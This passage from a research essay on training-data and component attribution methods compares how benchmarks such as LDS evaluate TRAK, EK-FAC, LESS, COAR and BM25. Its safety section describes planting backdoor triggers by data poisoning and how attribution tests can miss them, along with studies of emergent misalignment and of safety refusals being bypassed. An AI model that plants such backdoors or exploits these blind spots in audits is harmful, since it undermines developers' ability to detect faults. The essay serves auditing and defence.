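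Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as the value a certain function always returns. They checked whether each method ranked the documents about a fact first, since the model could have learned the fact only from those documents. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's share to almost nothing. BM25 did well throughout, because each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the right documents.

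Gradient methods could use this information too. Yu and colleagues changed the loss whose gradients they compare, so that words the model already predicts confidently still count, and used only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, several gradient methods found nearly all the right documents about functions.

Yu and colleagues also tested their changes on an existing benchmark by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. The accuracy drop grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK with the new loss, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. So the same flaw can weaken a method on both tests.

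Shared wording explains much of BM25's success. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution in language models, reports that simple baselines often won earlier tests of this kind. When *DATE-LM* changed the facts consistently, so that matching words no longer identified the source, attribution methods beat both BM25 and the similarity of the model's internal representations. Retraining confirmed that the examples chosen by attribution influenced the model's answers.

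Simple similarity has done worse in broader tests. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) found low LDS scores for earlier methods based on internal representations, using models retrained on 100 subsets of the data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, cite experiments in which choosing web text by its similarity to a reference collection was no better than choosing at random.

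BM25 also can't substitute for a gradient method, because the two rank documents differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven language models. Gradient-based rankings had almost no correlation with rankings by general-purpose text similarity. The paper also tested how well one method's scores, with one weight fitted per test example, could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test where guessing is right 50% of the time. When the two methods were of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only if one used word overlap and the other text similarity.

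Even 65% is weak agreement, equivalent to a Kendall correlation of only 0.3. The fitted weight can also be negative, so two exactly opposite rankings would count as perfectly predictable. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that agreement on pairs may explain why different kinds of method often do similarly well on practical tasks, but agreement this weak gives the idea little support. They also didn't compare the rankings with retrained models, so we can't tell which rankings are closer to the truth.

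Some competing methods predict the results of training without attributing them to individual documents. A regression can predict the final loss from the share of each source in the training data, which makes it a datamodel with very large groups. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt for showing a language model a dataset and asking how a model fine-tuned on it would behave, even on unrelated questions. A good guess would predict the result of training without any attribution.

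Simple methods have matched or beaten attribution at finding relevant documents, but there is much less evidence that they match it at predicting the results of retraining.

### What counts as an explanation

The philosopher James Woodward holds that explanations answer questions about what would have been different under an intervention. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) applies this account to image classifiers and illustrates it with a flagpole. Given the position of the sun, one can calculate the height of the pole from the length of its shadow, or the reverse. But only the height explains the shadow, because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, whereas changing the shadow with a second lamp would not change the pole's height.

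On this account, predicting the results of interventions is a large part of explaining, but the choice of units also matters. Sani and colleagues argue that single pixels are often the wrong level for explaining a classifier's answer. They use features such as the colour of a bird's wing, although the network computes its answer from pixels.

Other philosophers, such as Millière and Buckner (2024) in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, ask for more. They describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a system's parts, what the parts do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. They note that one could write out a language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this would be useless as an explanation. They value interventions as a way of discovering the mechanism.

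*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can believe only for reasons outside the prophecy itself, such as the oracle's record. In the paper's terms, an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer.

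Two predictors are available for the filters in the fox classifier that back each other up. One is a table of the four on-off combinations and their results. The other is the statement that both filters detect grass and either is enough to raise the "dog" score. Both predict every ablation of the two filters perfectly, and on Woodward's account the table already explains something. A mechanist would object that the table leaves out the grass. Because of that omission, only the statement about grass predicts what happens if someone edits the lawn out of the photograph. Much of what mechanists want can therefore become further predictions, about changes to the input or to values inside the network, which narrows the disagreement. Explanatory faithfulness is a test of this kind, because it compares predicted activations with measured ones.

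Somebody has to be able to understand an explanation, and that requirement doesn't reduce to prediction. A network matches its own activations perfectly, so explanatory faithfulness alone doesn't rule out the trivial answer of using the network as its own explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect a good explanation to compress what it explains.

### Five additions to the test

That suggests limiting the size of the predictor. A size limit rules out using the network to explain itself, along with any eight-billion-parameter explainer. It still allows retraining, because a training program may be only a few hundred lines long. A compute limit rules out retraining but still allows running an ablated network, which takes a single forward pass. A test for both data and component attribution would need both limits.

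Size also depends on what one counts. COAR describes a ResNet-50's answer on one photograph with 22,721 numbers, about a thousandth of the network's roughly 25.6 million parameters. But every photograph needs its own scores, so for more than about 1,100 photographs there are more scores than parameters. A short description also isn't necessarily clear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which isn't obviously easier to understand than the file it compresses.

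Another option is to test the predictor on new kinds of intervention. Shah and colleagues did this to a small extent by changing the share of filters they ablated. A predictor that relies on quirks of one kind of ablation will probably fail on another. But good scores can fail too, as Dhawan's scores for zero ablation did on mean replacement, which they were not meant to predict. Simply running the network with each intervention applied, on the other hand, would pass every test. These tests suit broad claims like "this filter detects grass", which ought to hold under many interventions.

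Transfer to other models is a poor test of whether an attribution method explains a particular model's behavior. BM25 transfers perfectly to any model trained on the same documents because it ignores the model. A correct account of one training run may also be useless for the next. In the language models of Lee and colleagues, for example, rankings of text blocks barely agreed between seeds. Transfer can support a claim about how a kind of data usually affects training, but it is no evidence about why one particular classifier labeled a fox as a dog.

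A more direct test would give one group of people the explanation and another group only some past results, then ask both to predict the results of new interventions without running anything. This would be slow, and the outcome would depend on who took part. Success at a practical task isn't a good substitute, because a program may do the task with the scores alone. Shah and colleagues chose filters by score to correct mistakes, which doesn't require knowing why those filters matter.

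The most practical addition to every benchmark is a black-box baseline, a predictor without access to what the explanation is supposed to reveal. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined language models that describe another model's activations in words. On some tasks, they did as well when given only the other model's input text, so those tasks don't test knowledge of the activations. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) studied models that predict their own behaviour. In one test, a model's predictions improved after fine-tuning, but so did predictions averaged over many models without using the model in question, because fine-tuning had made that model's behaviour more typical. Only the improvement beyond that average counts as self-knowledge.

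If $S$ is a method's score, $S_0$ the baseline's and $S_{\max}$ the noise ceiling, the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves is

$$G=\frac{S-S_0}{S_{\max}-S_0}.$$

When Qwen explains itself and the baseline is the explainer without the inserted value, $G$ is $(64.0-59.9)/(100-59.9)$, or 10%. For Llama it is 6%. These figures measure only what the inserted value adds, because the baseline is still a copy of the target. A stricter baseline would be a different model without the value.

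COAR needs its own baseline, such as its scores averaged over other photographs. Some ablations damage a classifier's answers on nearly every photograph, so this average might predict the fox's margin fairly well. If it did almost as well as the fox's own scores, those scores would mostly reflect which filters the classifier needs in general and explain little about the fox.

Comparison with a baseline can identify predictors that succeed without using the model, but not opaque predictors that do use it. The limits on size and compute are still necessary to catch those.

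### Five questions about training data

Matlin and colleagues approach the problem from the perspective of developers who choose training data. They separate five questions and the evidence each requires, rather than adding conditions to one test.

| Question | Evidence needed | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and a stated counterfactual | That the same data will be useful in later training |
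| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of the content and wording, and of rival explanations | That the model really depends on the pattern people noticed |
| Does the relationship predict unseen outcomes? | Predictions checked against evidence not used to make them | That a forecast of attribution scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
| Does a change to the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and includes side effects | That the reason for the change was right, or that it will work elsewhere |
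| How does the data shape the computation? | A separately validated account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | That this account identifies the best data for the future |

The prediction test belongs in the third row, where the warning is about people who forecast attribution scores. The LDS avoids that problem by comparing forecasts with the outputs of retrained models, but only for the kind of subset tested. The fourth row applies to the most useful predictors, because a developer can make a successful change for the wrong reason.

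Matlin and colleagues illustrate the table with a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model's general text prediction 21% worse. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and stray high-scoring tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then penalised only the dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of all tokens. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

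This is good evidence that the change worked, and some evidence about why. But the larger models trained on the same text, so the study doesn't show whether the same property identifies harmful passages in a new collection. A simple classifier that flags toxic words might do as well with less compute.

Matlin and colleagues propose an experiment to settle such doubts, though they haven't run it. Researchers would use attribution on one collection to find a property of useful text, turn it into a rule, and apply the rule to a separate collection with no further attribution. They would compare the rule with simpler ways of choosing data, such as classifiers, mixture regressions, or filters based on how well a model predicts each text. Every method would get the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the rule, so the simpler methods could use the difference for more training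 data or more trials. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if rules from attribution don't outperform the simpler methods. They suggest checking the attribution scores against retrained small models to tell whether a loss came from a false idea about the data or from inaccurate scores.

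## Average scores and rare causes that matter for safety

Developers who choose training data mostly want a model that is better overall, while a safety auditor wants to find the cause of a particular dangerous behaviour. That behaviour may appear on one request in ten thousand and come from a handful of training examples or components. An attribution method can therefore get an excellent average score and still be useless for finding the cause.

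### Ten photographs among 50,000

Suppose an attacker has planted ten photographs among the 50,000 that the fox classifier trains on. Each shows a fox with a small blue square in one corner and carries the label "dog". The trained classifier then calls any fox with a blue square a dog. This is a backdoor, and the square is its trigger. The auditor wants to know how the classifier would treat such photographs if it had never seen the ten. (The figures are invented.)

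If each random subset leaves out 1% of the data, or 500 photographs, the chance that it leaves out all ten is

$$\frac{500}{50{,}000}\cdot\frac{499}{49{,}999}\cdots\frac{491}{49{,}991}\approx 10^{-20}.$$

| Share of the data removed | Chance of removing at least one of the ten | Chance of removing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10% | 65% | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

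A test with 100 subsets at 1% will include about ten that lack one planted photograph and probably none that lack two. Removing half of the data helps with a group of ten, but the chance of removing all forty mislabelled foxes is still only about one in a trillion.

A method can therefore miss the backdoor with almost no drop in its score. Suppose that removing any planted photograph raises the margin on a triggered fox by 0.5, that these effects add up exactly, and that the ordinary photographs give the margin a standard deviation of 1 across subsets. Suppose also that a method scores every ordinary photograph correctly but scores all ten planted ones as zero. The planted photographs add only $10\times0.01\times0.99\times0.5^2=0.025$ to the variance, so the method's correlation with the measured margins is $1/\sqrt{1.025}=0.99$. Yet the method predicts that removing all ten planted photographs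 would leave the margin unchanged, when their removal would raise it by 5.

A redundant backdoor is even easier to miss. If any three of the ten photographs are enough to teach the model the backdoor, a test that removes 1% of the training data will almost always leave enough of them in. Each photograph's correct score in that test is therefore zero, and each of the forty mislabelled foxes scored almost zero for the same reason. A method that misses the backdoor then gets a perfect score of 1 on the test.

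The score also averages over test inputs. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a method that scores 0.96 on ordinary inputs and 0 on triggered ones averages 0.9999 × 0.96, or 0.9599. Most tests would miss even that small difference, because 2,000 randomly chosen inputs have an 82% chance of including no triggered ones. An auditor who knows the trigger can avoid this problem by testing only on triggered inputs, but the random removals will still almost never remove the whole cause.

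### A backdoor in an image classifier

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on a backdoor they had planted. They added a blue square to half of the airplane photographs in CIFAR-10 (2,500 of the 50,000 training photographs) and trained a ResNet-18. Adding the square to test photographs lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. The researchers computed COAR's scores for ten photographs with and without the square and looked for the components whose scores differed most. Ablating 25 of these components, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on photographs with the square from 37% to 84% and changed accuracy on photographs without it by no more than one percentage point. The correlation between the model's outputs with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92.

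Ablating a random 10% of the components, as COAR did for CIFAR-10, switches off only two or three of those 25 on average. Scores built from random interventions can therefore find a concentrated cause, even though the interventions almost never test the whole cause at once. This presumably worked because the components had measurable effects of their own. If they had been perfect backups for each other, small random ablations might have missed them.

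The experiment is easier than an audit because the researchers knew the trigger, which they needed to make the pairs. It is also easier because the planted photographs were not rare, making up 5% of the training set.

A related experiment suggests that a fix developed on an artificial fault can also work on a real one. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, can misclassify an object that has a written word on it. Shah and colleagues chose components to ablate using pictures with artificially added text. Ablating them raised accuracy from 51% to 89% on such pictures and from 54% to 86% on pictures with real written text.

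### Removing the top-ranked examples

A researcher can remove the examples that a method ranks highest, rather than random subsets, then retrain the model and check whether the behaviour goes away. Several recent studies have done this for harmful behaviour in language models.

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They asked it 44 questions ten times each, and another model judged about 45% of the answers to be misaligned. They then ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and retrained the model twelve times for each way of filtering the data.

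| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

A random 5% of the examples was enough to produce the full misalignment, so the 80% left after removing the top of the ranking contained the cause many times over. The drop of only five points therefore doesn't show whether the ranking was bad or the cause was redundant, and the same ambiguity affects any test that only removes the top-ranked examples.

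Paulo and colleagues got a more informative result by dividing the ranking into tenths and training a model on each. Training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points compared with a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20, with a broadly steady trend in between. The scores are therefore informative across the whole dataset, not just at its extremes. Part of the difference may come from how well the models learned the narrow task of giving bad career advice, since models trained on the least influential fifth also did this less often.

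The rankings were specific to each model. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, but correlations between different models were usually 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. An auditor without the resources to score a large model's data therefore can't safely use another model's ranking instead.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, refuses many harmful requests but sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Before its last stage of training, the model almost never did this. That stage used 378,341 pairs of answers, each marked with the answer the model should prefer. In some pairs, an automatic grader had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal.

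Xiao and Aranguri represented each pair by the difference between the earlier model's internal activations on the two answers. They represented the fault the same way, using harmful and harmless answers to 150 prompts, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the fault's. They compared this ranking with LESS and with a language model's toxicity ratings of the answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers to 120 test prompts after retraining. The share was 7.6% when no pairs were removed.

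| Pairs removed | Random | LESS | Toxicity ratings | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

All three rankings found pairs that mattered. The rate in the random column varies by more than a percentage point with no trend, which suggests that retraining alone can shift it that much. The order of the methods is therefore uncertain in most rows. The rise for LESS from 3.1% to 5.8% is harder to explain by chance, and it means that removing more of the supposed causes made the model worse.

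Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs lowered the rate further, to 1.7%. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 72.5% to about 68%, but swapping random pairs lowered it just as much, so the loss came from how many pairs were swapped rather than which ones.

None of the removals in the table brought the rate back to nearly zero, and the table can't show where the rest came from. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 30,000 pairs from a variant of the activation ranking, the rate was still 4.5%. It fell to 1.2% when they instead removed all the data from the four language models that had supplied a disproportionate share of the variant's top-ranked answers, so pairs outside the top 30,000 had evidently contributed too. In general, a good result from removing the top-ranked examples shows that those examples mattered, but not which others the method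 missed.

### When the cause doesn't resemble the behaviour

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested faster alternatives to influence functions on four datasets, each half harmful and half harmless. The fastest, vector filtering, measures how far a model's activations on a training example point in a direction that represents "evil". It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161. Vector filtering worked well when the harmful half consisted of bad medical advice or offensive opinions. When the harmful half consisted of mistakes in school mathematics, which can also make a model misaligned, it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Methods that used gradients were more reliable there. Concept Influence, which computes an influence function for the "evil" direction instead of for a particular answer, did best on all four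 datasets.

This failure matters for audits because similarity to the behaviour is least reliable when the examples look innocent. Those cases are harder for auditors, who would suspect a document full of threats even without attribution.

The same experiments show how ordinary data can hide a cause. Qwen2.5-7B had an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, and about ten times that after training on just the top-ranked examples. An auditor who tested only the model trained on the full dataset might conclude that the data was nearly harmless.

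Kowal and colleagues also filtered a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on just the 5% that vector filtering rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The lower "evil" score may be partly due to training on less data, since that score rose with the amount of training.

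### Recall of planted causes

When researchers plant the cause themselves, they can measure a method's recall, the share of the planted examples it finds, without further retraining. *DATE-LM* includes such a test, with 66 to 97 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones. It scores each ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all the unsafe conversations come first and below 0.01 for a random order. A harder version adds conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. These are safe but resemble the unsafe ones in subject and style. The table gives averages over three sets of unsafe conversations.

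| Method | Without safe look-alikes | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| LESS, on Pythia-1B | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| LESS, on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| EK-FAC, on Pythia-1B | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Attribution methods evidently found many of the planted conversations by their style. In one of the three sets, where the unsafe requests follow a regular pattern, LESS on Pythia-1B fell from a perfect score to 0.48. Planted causes tend to have such patterns because somebody wrote or collected them for one purpose. The causes of a natural fault may have nothing obvious in common, so recall is probably higher in these tests than it would be in an audit.

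An auditor usually has a bad reply from the model and no reference answer. The main test, however, used attribution methods to trace the sources of reference answers taken from the unsafe datasets. When the methods were applied to Pythia's own unsafe replies instead, LESS's average fell from 0.70 to below 0.04, and on two of the three sets every attribution method did about as well as a random order.

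The retraining studies suggest contrasting harmful replies with harmless ones as a remedy. Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the activations of a harmless answer from those of a harmful one. Paulo and colleagues gave misaligned and aligned replies to the same question opposite signs, so that whatever the replies had in common, such as being in English, would cancel. Both started from the model's own replies and found examples that changed its behaviour. Nobody seems to have tried this contrast on the *DATE-LM* test, though it would be easy to check there.

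A method can also be better at finding planted examples without being better at finding causes. Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice, and WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with WildGuard reduced misalignment no more than filtering with EK-FAC did. Some bad examples matter much more than others, but a count of planted examples gives them all equal weight.

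*DATE-LM* also retrained models without the 30 top-ranked conversations, but those results are too noisy to show which method works best. On Llama-3.1-8B, comparing the model's internal representations found one set of unsafe conversations almost perfectly (0.98), but removing the 30 conversations it ranked highest raised the share of successful attacks from 60% to 74%. On another set, removing the 30 conversations that LESS ranked highest led to a lower attack rate (23%) than never training on unsafe conversations (32%). The benchmark averages over five rounds of replies, which doesn't remove the randomness of retraining.

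### Worst cases and chosen groups

Experimenters can look at how a circuit does on its worst inputs instead of on average. Miller and colleagues and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) both warn that average faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured how large those failures are in three published circuits. They tested each circuit on a million pairings of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement values. The table shows the divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, where zero is a perfect match.

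| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Completing a description of Python code | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Comparing years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

For the name task, the worst cases often involved a romantic object such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such sentences. For the year task, the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. Two circuits with similar average scores could differ greatly in their worst cases.

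A maximum depends on how many inputs the experimenter tries, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how to bound a percentile. Take $n$ independent inputs, sort their divergences, and use the $k$-th smallest as the estimate. It is at least as large as the true $p$-th percentile whenever fewer than $k$ inputs fall below that percentile, which has probability

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p)\le k-1\big).$$

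With 1,049 inputs, the value at the 99.5% mark of the sample is above the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236 inputs. Testing that many inputs is feasible with ablations but not with retraining. The bound also applies only to the kind of input in the sample. The name-task prompts used eight objects, so the test doesn't measure what happens with a ninth. If a trigger appears in one input in 10,000, a random sample needs about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

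Directly testing a group that might be affected is much more efficient, but the auditor has to think of the group first. Shah and colleagues studied a classifier of celebrity photographs with 96% accuracy overall but only 47% on its worst subgroup. They used COAR's scores for 20 training photographs from each subgroup to find 26 components whose ablation raised the worst subgroup's accuracy to 85% and lowered overall accuracy by 5%. For a classifier of birds, ablating 210 components raised the worst subgroup's accuracy from 64% to 83% without lowering overall accuracy. An average over all photographs would have hidden both the problem and most of the improvement.

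Rare effects can also appear in only a few training runs, and measures such as those of Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the whole distribution of outcomes instead of its average. Panda and colleagues' poisoned fine-tuning data included a mildly cynical story about Joe Biden's childhood, whose gradients looked ordinary at most of the 100 checkpoints but stood out at a few. LESS, which averages over checkpoints, didn't rank the story among the most influential examples, while Panda and colleagues' method put it in the top 10%. Confirming an effect that appears in few runs requires retraining many times. If an example matters in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all miss its effect.

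### How far the defence of averages holds

Random removals have two advantages over all these alternatives. They are hard to game because the subsets can't be known in advance, so a method has to score ordinary examples accurately as well as striking ones. By contrast, a method can do well at finding planted text just by recognising its style. Random removals also make methods comparable, since every method is tested on the same retrained models. When researchers instead remove each method's own top-ranked examples, every method gets a different retrained model with its own noise, which is why so many close comparisons in the tables above are undecided.

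Both advantages have limits. Park and colleagues tuned TRAK's shrinkage to the LDS, and scores are comparable only for the same subsets, model and output. More seriously, the defence concerns only comparisons between methods. It gives a good reason to prefer a method with an LDS of 0.9 to one with 0.3 for ordinary questions about data, but it doesn't show that either would find the ten photographs.

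Experimenters can keep much of the benefit by changing what they remove at random. In the example with ten planted photographs, suppose each subset also has a one-half probability of losing all ten together, and the test uses only triggered foxes. Removing the group changes the margin by 5, so it now adds about $5^2\times\tfrac14=6.25$ to the variance instead of 0.025. The correlation for the method that scored all ten zero falls from 0.99 to about 0.37. Every method is still tested on the same subsets, and none has information about which photographs belong to the group.

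The experimenter has to know the cause in advance, which is easy if it was planted but impossible if nobody has discovered it. A partial substitute is to remove natural groups of data, such as everything from one website or one author. In OLMo 2's preference data, the obvious way to group the answers is by which of the 20 language models wrote them. A random half of those groups would leave out any given four about once in 20 draws, so even a modest number of retrainings would include some without the four models whose data Xiao and Aranguri removed. This can work only if the cause is concentrated in a few groups. If an attacker spread ten documents over ten websites, removing whole websites at random would remove all ten no more often than removing individual documents at random.
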